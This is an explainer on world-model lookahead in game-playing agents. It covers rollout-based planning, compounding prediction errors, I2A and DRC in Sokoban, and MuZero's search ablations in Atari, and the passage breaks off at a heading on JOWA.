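# World-model lookahead in game environments: agents that imagine future observations before acting

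## How an agent can use predicted observations to choose an action

An agent is a program that acts in an environment and observes the results. In world-model lookahead, the agent predicts what it would observe after a possible action, then uses that prediction to keep, change or reject the action. Researchers have tried the method mostly in games, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Pacman, Atari console games and Minecraft. Games are convenient because a computer can replay the same position thousands of times and count the wins, and in some games one careless move can put the agent at a disadvantage for the rest of the game. Researchers usually compare lookahead agents with an agent that responds directly to what it currently sees.

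### The loop and its terms

At each step, the agent receives an observation, here usually an image, and picks an action. The action changes the game, which then returns a new observation. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that builds such models, distinguishes the observation from the state, a complete description of the situation that an agent never sees directly. The difference hardly matters in Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, but it matters a great deal in Minecraft, where the observation leaves out whatever is behind the player.

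Write $o_t$ for the observation at time $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. A policy $\pi$ is the rule or network that maps what the agent has observed to an action, in the simplest case $a_t = \pi(o_t)$. A world model $M$ is a learned model that predicts the next observation from the past and a proposed action:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = M(o_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

The hat on $\hat{a}_t$ marks a proposed action, and the hat on $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ marks an imagined observation, which comes from the world model $M$ rather than the game. Given $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ and another proposed action, $M$ predicts $\hat{o}_{t+2}$. Repeating this step until $\hat{o}_{t+H}$ produces a chain of proposed actions and imagined observations called a rollout. The rollout's horizon, $H$, is the number of steps it extends into the future.

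According to World Labs, people use the term "world model" for video generators, physics simulators and systems that output actions. A narrower sense is enough for lookahead. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines it by three properties: the predictions depend on the action, the model can run for many steps on its own output, and something downstream uses the predictions to make a decision.

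Many world models predict a compact vector and never generate an image. An encoder compresses the observation into this vector, called the latent state $z_t$, and the model uses it to predict the next one. In one early system that Zidan and colleagues describe, the encoder reduces a frame of 64 by 64 pixels to 32 numbers. An optional decoder can turn the vector back into an image. Predicting in latent space usually takes less computation, but without a decoder a person has no image to check.

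### Practice beforehand, or lookahead at the moment of decision

An agent can use a world model during training or when choosing an action. In training in imagination, the policy learns from rollouts much as it would from real games, and it needs no rollouts when it later acts. In lookahead, the agent runs one or more rollouts from its current position and uses them to choose its next action. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) explains that the textbook names for these uses are background planning and decision-time planning, respectively.

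A forward policy picks its action without first predicting the action's outcome, though it may still reason in text before it acts. It may also have learned entirely from training in imagination, so a system with "imagination" in its name doesn't necessarily look ahead when it plays.

Training in imagination and lookahead both require a trained world model, but they use computation at different times. Training in imagination uses it before the agent is put to work, and the policy keeps what it learned, so each later decision is quick. Lookahead uses computation at every move, and the amount grows with the number and length of the rollouts. Alver and Precup (2022) point out in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the agent usually discards the results once it has picked an action. It then starts again at the next position.

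Murphy (2025), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, calls lookahead "much slower" but gives two reasons to use it. First, it tailors the choice to the current position, whereas a forward policy has to generalize from positions it met in training. Second, a world model can learn from data that contain no rewards, and lookahead can then use it to pursue whatever goal someone sets, even if that goal changes. Theory does not settle whether a world model is better used for lookahead (decision-time planning) or for training a policy in advance (background planning). Alver and Precup found that background planning did better in the classical versions of both methods, which store their estimates in tables, while decision-time planning did as well or better in modern versions. They describe their experiments as illustrative. The two uses can also be combined, with a policy trained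 in imagination proposing the actions that lookahead then examines.

### Three routes from a rollout to an action

A rollout is only a prediction, and something has to turn it into a choice.

One way an agent can choose is to propose several candidate actions or action sequences, predict the outcome of each, score those outcomes and execute the candidate that scores best. *EMERGE-Policy* (2026), a robot system, does this with five candidate sequences of sixteen actions each. It executes only the beginning of the winning sequence before choosing again, and each selection adds about 1.2 seconds. This method depends on the list of candidates, since the agent can't choose a good move it didn't propose, and just as much on the score being a decent guide to success.

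A rollout can also serve as extra input to the policy, $a_t = \pi(o_t, \hat{\tau}_t)$, where $o_t$ is the current observation and $\hat{\tau}_t$ is the rollout. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), setting the horizon to zero empties the rollout and leaves an ordinary policy. This approach needs no explicit score, because the network learns during training how to use the rollout. The network may learn to discount predictions that tend to be wrong, but it may also learn to ignore the rollout altogether, which would be hard to detect from the outside.

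The remaining method is review, in which the agent proposes one action, imagines its outcome, and then approves or revises the proposal. In *AWAM-0* (2026), another robot system, fixed rules check one imagined outcome per proposal. The system sends rejected or uncertain proposals back to its planner with feedback, and the robot does not move in the meantime. Review takes little computation if first proposals are mostly good, since the agent needs further rollouts only after a rejection. If the reviewer approves every proposal, review adds computation without changing what the agent does.

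### A Sokoban position worked by hand

In Sokoban the player walks around a walled grid and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square, provided the square beyond is free. There is no pull, so a box in a corner is a permanent loss, as *PACE* (2026) notes in its account of the rules. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses the term "trap states" for positions from which the goal is out of reach, and counts among them a box against a wall from which it can reach no target. The version that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, study has an 8-by-8 grid and four boxes. One box is enough to show the difficulty:

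```
    1 2 3
  # # # # #
a # # . # #
b # # . T #
c # . B . #
d # . P . #
  # # # # #
```

Here # is wall, a dot is floor, P is the player (on d2), B the box (on c2) and T the target (on b3). To keep the example short, we count only pushes as steps, not the player's walking between them.

The box has to move one square up and one square right. The player stands directly below it, so moving up once pushes the box next to the target. A forward policy that has learned to shorten the distance between boxes and targets would very plausibly make that push.

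When the agent rolls this out, the first imagined frame looks excellent, with the box on b2, next to the target. But to push the box right, the player would have to stand on b1, which is a wall. To push it back down, the player would have to stand on a2, which can only be reached through the box's own square. A push to the left runs into the wall. The only remaining option is another push up, and the second imagined frame shows the box on a2, in a dead end with walls on three sides, so the game is lost.

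In the other order, the player walks around to c1, pushes the box right to c3, then walks to d3 and pushes it up onto b3. The second imagined frame of this rollout shows a solved puzzle. An agent that scores candidates would pick this plan, and an agent that reviews its own proposal would reject pushing up first and look for something else. One step of lookahead probably would not have been enough, because both plans leave the box one square from the target after one push.

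This method relies on the imagined frames being right. Suppose the world model makes one mistake in the first imagined frame and shows the wall at b1 as floor. In that frame, the player can walk from c1 to b1 and push the box right, onto the target. Both plans then appear to solve the puzzle in two pushes, but the bad plan takes four moves and the good one takes six. An agent that prefers the shorter solution chooses the bad plan and pushes the box up. The next real observation shows the wall at b1, but the box is already stuck.

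The mistake caused harm because it made a bad plan look good. If the model had instead predicted a wall in the path of a bad plan, the agent would have dropped that plan and lost nothing. An agent that picks the best-looking rollout therefore tends to pick one with errors that make it look better than it is, and comparing more rollouts gives the agent more chances to find such errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation and warns that it gets worse the more an agent plans with a flawed model.

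### How prediction errors accumulate

Longer rollouts reveal later traps, but they also leave more room for mistakes. If a world model predicts each step correctly with probability $p$, the chance that a rollout of $n$ steps contains no mistake is $p^n$:

| Accuracy per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps | Falls below one half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 36% | 14 steps |
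| 85% | 85% | 44% | 4% | 5 steps |

At 95% accuracy per step, nearly two in three twenty-step rollouts contain at least one error. The bottom row is also realistic. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tested a world model for ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, and found that it predicted 84–86% of next observations exactly when it kept training alongside the policy. The accuracy of a fixed world model fell from 81% to 68% as its policy kept learning. Exact matching is a strict test, though, because many differences in wording would not change the agent's decision.

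The formula assumes that every prediction is equally likely to be right, whatever happened before it, and that no later step corrects an earlier mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state both assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, where they apply the same formula to language models. For world models, the independence assumption is doubtful from the second step on, because only the first prediction starts from a real observation. Each later prediction starts from the model's own output, which may be a situation that cannot occur in the game and that training did not prepare the model for. Asadi and colleagues identify the interaction between an imperfect model and an inaccurate input as the source of compounding error, which is the growth of prediction error as a model works from its own predictions.

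One error makes the next more likely, so true accuracy can fall faster than $p^n$. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect in language models keeping a long running sum. When they planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped, except in models that reasoned before answering. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that dependence between errors can also help. If a world model gets every step wrong in one rollout out of twenty and no steps wrong in the others, its accuracy per step is still 95%, and 95% of its twenty-step rollouts are flawless.

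When prediction errors vary in size, as with the position of a moving object, the standard analysis bounds how large they can get. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in one step and $L$ the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two states. For $L$ above 1, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a worst-case error after $H$ steps that grows roughly like $\varepsilon L^H/(L-1)$. With $L = 1.2$ and twenty steps, that is about 190 times the largest one-step error. If $L$ is below 1, differences between states shrink. *SmallWorlds* (2025) measured several world models over increasingly long rollouts and found that error grew exponentially in one of them but much more slowly in three others. On a task with a spinning object, the error even fell, probably because the object came to rest.

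Agents commonly limit the errors that build up over a rollout by keeping rollouts short and planning again after each real observation. Asadi and colleagues instead propose a model that predicts the result of a whole action sequence directly from the real starting state, so it never uses its own predictions as input.

The model with the best one-step accuracy may not be the best one for planning. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) compared three trained versions of one latent world model in a very simple environment, two rooms joined by a door. Their one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. For nearby goals, more accurate versions succeeded more often. For distant goals, the least accurate version planned best by a wide margin, and the other two finished farther from the goal than random actions did. This result comes from one environment with one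 training run per version, so the reversal may not be general, but it is still a good reason to measure task success directly.

### What a fair comparison requires

If an agent with lookahead wins more games than a forward policy, lookahead is one of several possible explanations, and a good experiment rules out the others.

A lookahead agent and its control should start from the same base model and learn from the same data. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) uses a control agent built from the same pretrained network and trained on the same tasks, which outputs actions without imagining images first. But the lookahead agent has also learned to predict images, and that may have taught it how the game works whether or not it imagines anything during play. *Fast-WAM* (2026) raises this point about world-action models, networks trained to predict future video and actions together, and addresses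 it by keeping video prediction in training but leaving it out when the robot acts. *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) compares its full model with a variant whose action network cannot access the predicted future, while the observation encoder, the action network and its training objective stay the same.

Both agents should also receive the same number of real observations. Many agents commit to an action chunk, which is several actions chosen together and executed before the agent uses another real observation. An agent that sees the real board after every move needs imagined boards much less than one that must play five moves without seeing it. If the lookahead agent sees the board after every move and the other agent sees it after every fifth, the result mixes the effect of lookahead with the effect of more frequent observation. Using chunks of five for both agents makes the comparison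 fair, but the result may not hold for agents that see the board after every move.

Computation is harder to equalize, but experimenters should at least report it, because a forward policy can also benefit from extra computation. Bush and colleagues studied a Sokoban agent that has no explicit world model and runs its network three times per move. They could read the routes along which it planned to push boxes from its internal activity, and altering those plans changed its behavior accordingly. Agents of this type play better with additional passes, and Bush and colleagues cite work in which such agents beat MuZero, which searches a learned model, at Sokoban. If a lookahead agent outperforms a rival while using ten times the computation, the result therefore doesn't show that the imagined frames caused the improvement.

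Finally, comparing results requires identical tests, even in details that seem minor. Singh ran the same world model, with the same weights and planner, on the same fifty episodes and changed only how the goal was set, and success fell from 84% to 8%.

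## Imagination-Augmented Agents in Sokoban and MiniPacman

*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) introduced I2A, a DeepMind agent whose policy receives a set of imagined rollouts as extra input. I2A was tested on Sokoban and on MiniPacman, a small version of Pac-Man, and beat the forward policies of 2017 by a wide margin. Two years later, a DeepMind team with several of the same members outperformed it with a network that has no world model, which makes the original result harder to interpret. Researchers have kept returning to these games, and *Train An Imaginative Agent* still tests imagined rollouts on Sokoban.

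### How I2A turns rollouts into a move

I2A's world model is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. It predicts the next frame and the reward (the points the game gives for that step) from the current frame and a proposed action. Weber and colleagues trained it beforehand on games played by a half-trained forward policy, because random play earns few rewards in some games, and then froze it.

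I2A runs one rollout for each available action, five in Sokoban. Each rollout begins with its assigned action, and a small network called the rollout policy picks the rest. Using the full agent to pick them would require further rollouts at every imagined step, so the rollout policy learns to imitate the full agent from the current frame alone. Each rollout shows roughly what would happen if the agent took the assigned action and then carried on as usual.

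An encoder condenses each rollout by processing every imagined frame with a convolutional network, attaching the predicted reward, and feeding the result to an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one input to the next. The LSTM receives the frames from last to first, though Weber and colleagues found that the order hardly mattered. In Sokoban, the encoder summarizes each rollout as 512 numbers, and I2A joins the five rollouts' summaries into one vector of 2,560 numbers.

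I2A also has an ordinary forward path, a convolutional network whose only input is the real frame. The final layers combine its output with the summaries:

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_t) = f\big(g(o_t),\, E(\hat{\tau}_1), \ldots, E(\hat{\tau}_5)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the forward path, $E$ the encoder, $\hat{\tau}_i$ the rollout that begins with action $i$, and $f$ the final layers. Reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward, trains $f$, $g$ and $E$ together.

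### Results in Sokoban

The Sokoban levels had four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid, and a generator produced new ones throughout, so the agent could not memorize solutions. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

With five-step rollouts, I2A solved about 85% of Sokoban levels. The standard baseline stayed under 60% after a billion steps of training, and an enlarged baseline with slightly more parameters than I2A reached 70%. Training I2A's world model took fewer than 100 million additional frames. Even counting those frames, I2A was ahead of the baselines after about 300 million.

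A more informative control kept I2A's architecture but replaced the world model with one that returns its input unchanged, so the encoder of this "copy-model" agent receives five rollouts in which nothing changes. The agent has as many trainable parameters as I2A and processes the same number of rollout steps, yet it did far worse. Extra size and computation therefore don't explain I2A's lead over it. Weber and colleagues had also trained the world model separately, so I2A's other parts could not have learned about the game from the task of predicting images.

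The agent did better with three imagined steps than with one, and better still with five. With fifteen, it solved more than 90% of levels. The gains shrank as the rollouts grew, and fifteen steps made the agent so much slower that Weber and colleagues used five for their other experiments. The best agents needed about fifty moves to finish a level, so a five-step rollout covers about a tenth of a solution, but that is often enough to show that a push will leave a box stuck against a wall.

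Weber and colleagues also removed the reward predictions, leaving only the imagined frames. This agent learned more slowly but came close to the original I2A's performance after three billion steps, which the forward baseline never did. On levels with seven boxes, three more than in training, the original I2A solved 53%, compared with 23% for the forward baseline.

### Why bad predictions did little harm

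Weber and colleagues tested how much I2A depends on accurate predictions by giving it a deliberately poor world model with fewer parameters. Errors built up over five steps until objects vanished or appeared twice. I2A did about as well with this model as with the good one, and finished slightly ahead. Weber and colleagues attributed the difference to luck in the starting weights, though they could not rule out that the noisy predictions had helped training.

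They compared it with an agent that searches the rollouts directly. For each first action $a$, this agent adds up the predicted rewards and an estimate of what the last imagined frame is worth:

$$\hat{Q}(a) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \hat{r}_t^{\,a} + V(\hat{o}_T^{\,a})$$

The factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight, and $V$ is a learned estimate of the reward still to come. This agent is more likely to choose actions with higher totals. It did about as well as the forward baseline when it used the good world model, but its performance fell sharply with the poor one.

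If the poor model draws a second copy of a box on a target in the fourth imagined frame and predicts a point for it, an agent that sums predicted rewards counts that point and prefers the action because of the error. I2A's encoder learns how to use the imagined frames from the rewards that the agent earns in the real game. If boxes in late frames predict those rewards poorly, training reduces their influence, while the first frames, which are usually more accurate, can keep theirs. When a whole rollout is useless, the agent can still use its model-free path.

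The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder, because the search agent also lacks the forward path and has a much simpler final stage. Its curves also come from single runs. I2A trained with the poor model from the start, so the encoder could adapt to that model's particular mistakes. It might do much worse if the world model began to make new kinds of mistakes after training.

### Model calls compared with tree search

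Weber and colleagues also compared I2A with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible move sequences and runs more simulations on the branches that have looked best so far. They gave the search an exact simulator of Sokoban and a learned network to estimate the value of positions at the ends of branches.

Weber and colleagues counted model calls, each of which predicts one step. I2A makes 25 calls per move (five rollouts of five steps), or about 1,400 per level, and solved 87% of levels. Tree search needed 25,000 calls per level to match this and 100,000 to reach 95%. I2A also reached 95%, with about 4,000 calls per level, when it could play whole levels in a nearly perfect world model, with up to ten retries, and then carry out the first solution it found. The researchers credit the rollout policy for the smaller number of calls, because it steers the simulations toward sensible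 moves.

Model calls are an imperfect measure of computation. Each I2A call produces a frame that the encoder must also process, while tree search must run its own value network, and the paper does not compare running times for the two. It does report that I2A took less than ten times as long per move as the forward baselines. The value network had learned from a policy that solved only about 60% of levels, and a better value network might have reduced the number of simulations.

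### MiniPacman

In MiniPacman the player collects food in a maze while ghosts give chase. After eating a power pill, the player can hunt the ghosts for 19 steps. Weber and colleagues set five tasks in this maze with different rewards and used one world model for all of them. These are the scores after 300 million steps:

| Task | I2A | Copy-model | Forward baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 334 | 33 | −35 |
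| Ambush | 294 | −30 | −40 |
| Rush | 214 | 178 | 1.3 |
| Avoid | 23 | 3 | −16 |
| Regular | 859 | 919 | 192 |

On Regular, the imagination agent scored more than four times as high as the baseline, but the copy-model agent scored even higher without any predictions. On Rush, the copy-model agent achieved most of the gain, so the architecture itself was evidently a large improvement on the baseline. Real predictions made the biggest difference in Hunt and Ambush, where catching a ghost earns 10 points and being caught loses 20. The ghosts follow fixed rules that depend on where the player is, so a good world model can predict where they will go.

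Generating every imagined frame takes a lot of computation. In *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) kept the I2A design but ran the rollouts in latent space, without drawing the frames. Their agents beat strong model-free baselines on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The agents improved further when the rollout policy learned to choose imagined actions that were informative to the agent, instead of imitating the agent's behavior.

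### An agent that pays to imagine

I2A runs the same number of rollouts before every move, even when the right move is obvious. Another DeepMind system, the Imagination-based Planner, chooses how much to imagine. Pascanu, Li and colleagues (2017) built it from four components in *Learning model-based planning from scratch*. A manager chooses whether to act or imagine, and a controller proposes an action. If the manager chose to act, the agent carries out the action in the environment. Otherwise, a world model predicts the result. In both cases, a memory records what happened, and the manager uses that record to make its next choice.

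The manager can also choose where to imagine from. If it always starts from the real state, the agent compares single actions. If it always continues from the latest imagined state, it builds one long rollout. A manager that can do either builds a tree.

Pascanu and colleagues penalized the manager for each imagined step but trained the controller only on task performance. In their main test, a spaceship had to reach its mothership while the gravity of five planets bent its path. In one version, the agent could fire its thrusters three times and imagine up to two firings before each. The more it could imagine, the better it did on a measure that combined fuel use with the final distance from the mothership. As the penalty rose, the manager imagined less and eventually not at all, and the flights got worse. Long rollouts worked better than single imagined actions, and trees of imagined actions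 worked better than either.

A preliminary experiment in small mazes used an exact simulator as the world model. The tree-building agent came roughly 25% closer to the best possible reward than agents limited to imagining single actions or one long rollout. But it could continue only from the real state or the latest imagined one, so to explore a side branch it had to return to the real state and imagine the shared part of the route again.

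*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) applied a similar idea to Sokoban with a learned world model. Its agent typically takes 19 imagined steps before each real one. At each imagined step it picks an action and decides whether to return to the real position. It also receives a short summary of its rollouts, including the average and best predicted returns for each action. After 50 million frames it solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the world model. The agent isn't penalized for imagining, and the number of imagined steps is the same before every move. It also chooses 20 actions for every one it plays, so these two figures alone don't show how much of the improvement comes from the predictions and how much from the extra computation.

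### A forward policy that learned to plan

The strongest objection to I2A came from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). "Model-free" here means without an explicit world model. The paper's network, DRC, is a stack of recurrent layers whose memory has the same layout as the board, so each square has its own place in memory. In the main version, DRC(3,3), three layers run three times per move, and the memory carries over to the next move. The network trains only on reward and never learns to predict frames.

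Guez and colleagues trained several networks on the same set of Sokoban levels and tested them on new ones:

| Agent | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a very deep convolutional network) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, fifteen-step rollouts | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a board-shaped memory | 5% | 74% |

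I2A had solved over 90% of levels in the original experiments. Guez and colleagues suggest that performance dropped because the agent now trained on a fixed set of levels, which it could overfit, and learned its world model alongside the policy instead of beforehand.

The plain convolutional network weakens the 2017 result even more than DRC does. It has no memory, no rollouts and about two million parameters, compared with almost eight million for I2A, yet it solved 92% of levels, while the 2017 baseline solved fewer than 60%. It had more layers than that baseline and a newer training algorithm. Much of I2A's original lead over forward policies was therefore probably due to a weak baseline. The copy-model comparison still shows that the predictions helped I2A's particular architecture. Guez and colleagues did not add rollouts to DRC, so their experiments don't show whether a world model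 would improve a strong forward policy.

DRC also had abilities that people usually associate with lookahead. When the number of boxes rose from four to seven, its success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points, while I2A's had fallen by 34. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them in ten hours, while a larger DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

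### What happens inside the network

Guez and colleagues defined planning by what an agent can do, which leaves open whether DRC forms plans or has just learned very good habits. Bush and colleagues tested this with a DRC agent in Sokoban levels that had a short and a long route. They added signals favoring the long route to the agent's internal activity. When they added the signals to the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. With random signals of similar strength, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

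In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted box movements up to fifty steps ahead from the network's activity with over 90% accuracy. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles before making an irreversible push. Its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the agent seems to use harmless moves to gain computing time.

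The two groups disagree about whether this amounts to search. Bush and colleagues saw the agent extend several routes at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and drop those that turned out to be blocked. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating them and picking the best. They found no sign that the network assigns values to competing plans, though they have low confidence in this conclusion.

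A later analysis of the network's weights, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), supports parts of both views. It identified groups of units that mark, for each square, the direction in which a box will leave it. Connections in the network extend these marks one square at a time. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this, both routes stayed active. The network therefore chooses between alternatives, but it doesn't compare their lengths. It tends to choose short routes only because they usually connect a box to a target first.

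The same weights encode where a box ends up after a push and that it can't enter a wall. The network learned these pieces of a world model from reward alone. DRC is still a forward policy by the definition used here, because it never produces an imagined observation, but it represents some consequences of its actions before it moves. Sokoban may be unusually favorable for this, since each push affects only neighboring squares and the network's memory has the shape of the board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a MiniPacman agent, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment.

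DRC's memory carries over between moves, so it can continue working on a plan, whereas I2A starts its rollouts afresh at each move. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compares Sokoban networks trained with and without memory between moves, at roughly equal computation per move. Networks with memory did better at all three computing budgets and needed only two to four layers to reach their best results. Those without it were still improving at sixteen layers under the largest budget. A lookahead agent for Sokoban should therefore be compared with a forward policy that has memory, which the 2017 baselines lacked.

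Explicit rollouts make an agent easier to predict. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained a separate network to forecast an agent's next five moves in Sokoban. Given only the current position and move, the network predicted all five of MuZero's moves correctly 40% of the time. Adding the most-visited rollout from MuZero's search of its learned model raised this to 87%. Access to DRC's internal activity improved the forecasts only moderately, about as much as the same kind of access did for a policy that shows no sign of planning.

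## Atari agents that search a learned model before each move

MuZero, another DeepMind agent, searches a learned world model before every move without producing images of its predictions. The search matters a great deal during training. Switching it off afterward lowers performance only a little in most Atari tests, but much more in Go. JOWA, a later Atari agent trained without search, benefits more from searching during play, at least in its largest version.

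### How MuZero chooses a move

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three connected networks:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \ldots, o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

In Atari, the representation network $h$ compresses the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them into a latent state $s^0$, a 6-by-6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. The dynamics network $g$ takes a latent state and a proposed action, and predicts the reward $r^k$ and the next latent state $s^k$, where $k$ counts the steps into the future. The prediction network $f$ takes any latent state and estimates a policy $p^k$, which gives each action a probability, and a value $v^k$, the reward still to come.

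MuZero's latent state only has to support good predictions of reward, value and policy, so it can omit scenery that never affects the score. MuZero has no decoder, so its lookahead produces no images, and its training never compares a latent state with a real screen.

MuZero uses these networks to run Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Weber and colleagues ran in an exact simulator of Sokoban. The tree begins with $s^0$ alone, and each simulation adds one predicted state:

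1. Starting from $s^0$, MuZero follows the most promising action at each state until it reaches an action it has not yet tried there.
2. The dynamics network predicts the reward and latent state that follow, and the prediction network estimates the policy and value at that new state.
3. MuZero adds the predicted rewards along the path to the final value estimate, and uses the total to update the average return of every action on the path.

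The most promising action is the one with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the action's average return so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1, $P$ is the probability that the policy gives it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The factor $c$ is about 1.25 in searches of this size. The second term favors actions that have high probability under the policy but that the search has rarely tried.

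Suppose 25 simulations have tried left 20 times and right five times. Left has an average return of 0.60 and a probability of 0.7, so its total is 0.60 + 0.21 = 0.81. Right has an average return of 0.55 and a probability of 0.3, so its total is 0.55 + 0.31 = 0.86. The next simulation tries right, although left has the better average.

After 50 simulations, MuZero chooses its move according to how often the search tried each action from $s^0$. A high visit count means that the action kept looking good, so it is less likely to reflect a single bad estimate than a high average from one or two visits. MuZero holds the chosen action for four frames and then searches again from the new screen.

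### How the policy learns from the search

The visit counts usually make a better policy than the network's initial output, so MuZero trains the network to reproduce them. If the network gives jumping a probability of 20% and the search spends 60% of its visits on jumping, training moves the network toward 60%. The next search in a similar position then starts from better probabilities. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) calls this loop expert iteration.

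MuZero trains its model on stretches of recorded play, feeding the dynamics network the five actions the agent took in each. At each step, it compares the predicted policy with the search's visit counts and the predicted reward with the real one. The value target is ten steps of real rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after them.

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero on 57 Atari games, using a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which has no world model. MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 games and trained on about half as many frames. But it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and R2D2 collected about 2,000 points.

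R2D2 differs from MuZero in many ways, so the researchers also ran a closer comparison on Ms. Pacman. They kept MuZero's network size and amount of training, but removed search from both training and play and replaced the learning method with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly. This agent learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. The comparison can't show which use of search mattered, because both were removed together.

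The researchers then varied only the number of simulations during play. Across the 57 games, scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then leveled off. An agent limited to one simulation, which amounts to following the policy network, performed well. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of the search by the end of training. Searching still helped somewhat in Ms. Pacman throughout training, and it helped much more in Go.

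### What search adds after training

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated three uses of MuZero's search: supplying the targets that the policy learns from, picking moves in training games (which changes the positions the agent learns from), and picking moves when the trained agent plays. In eight environments, the researchers trained versions of MuZero that lacked some of these uses.

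None of the versions in this table search during play. Full MuZero would score 100 in every row, and an untrained agent 0:

| Environment | Search for learning targets only | Search for training moves only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46 | 58 | 93 |
| Hero (Atari) | 92 | 109 | 100 |
| Minipacman | 68 | 105 | 97 |
| Sokoban | 69 | 0 | 88 |
| Go, 9-by-9 board | 49 | 35 | 56 |
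| Acrobot (balancing a double pendulum) | 0 | 28 | 33 |
| Cheetah (running) | 89 | 76 | 95 |
| Humanoid (standing) | 77 | 86 | 88 |
| Median | 69 | 67 | 90 |

A version that looked only one step ahead to compute its learning targets, and did no deeper search, had a median of 47. Adding search during training raised the median to 90, so search during play added only the last ten points.

Removing the search from play lowered the score in Ms. Pacman from 45,347 to 41,960 but barely changed it in Hero (29,917 with search, 29,970 without). These are only two Atari games, but the results are consistent with the small average gain from search that Schrittwieser and colleagues found across all 57.

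In some games, search had a much larger effect than the median effect. MuZero won 72% of its Go games against a strong amateur program when it used search and 40% when it didn't. In Sokoban, it solved 97% of levels with search and 85% without, so it failed about five times as often without search. An Atari player can usually recover from a slightly worse move, which may be why search matters less in Atari than in games where one bad move can decide the outcome.

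Shallow search was still useful for learning. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps during training, agents still reached reasonable performance, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees improved performance in Ms. Pacman, Sokoban and Go but lowered it in Minipacman.

More search during play didn't reliably help either. With 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, the median score across environments was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern outside Atari. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, they tested agents that search latent world models in visual control tasks. Between 3% and 80% of the usual search was enough for about the same success rate, depending on the model and the task.

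To test whether errors in the world model limit the benefit of search, Hamrick and colleagues let the trained agents search an exact simulator instead. The median gain over ordinary MuZero was only about two points. Ms. Pacman was an exception, with more than double the score at 625 simulations, but the simulator also contains information that the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. A better world model therefore probably wouldn't have made search during play much more useful in most of these environments.

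The lack of predicted images doesn't seem to be the problem either. In five of the environments, the researchers retrained MuZero to predict observations as well as rewards, values and policies. It started improving sooner in four of them and its model became somewhat more accurate, but search contributed about as much as before.

### JOWA: looking ahead after learning from recordings

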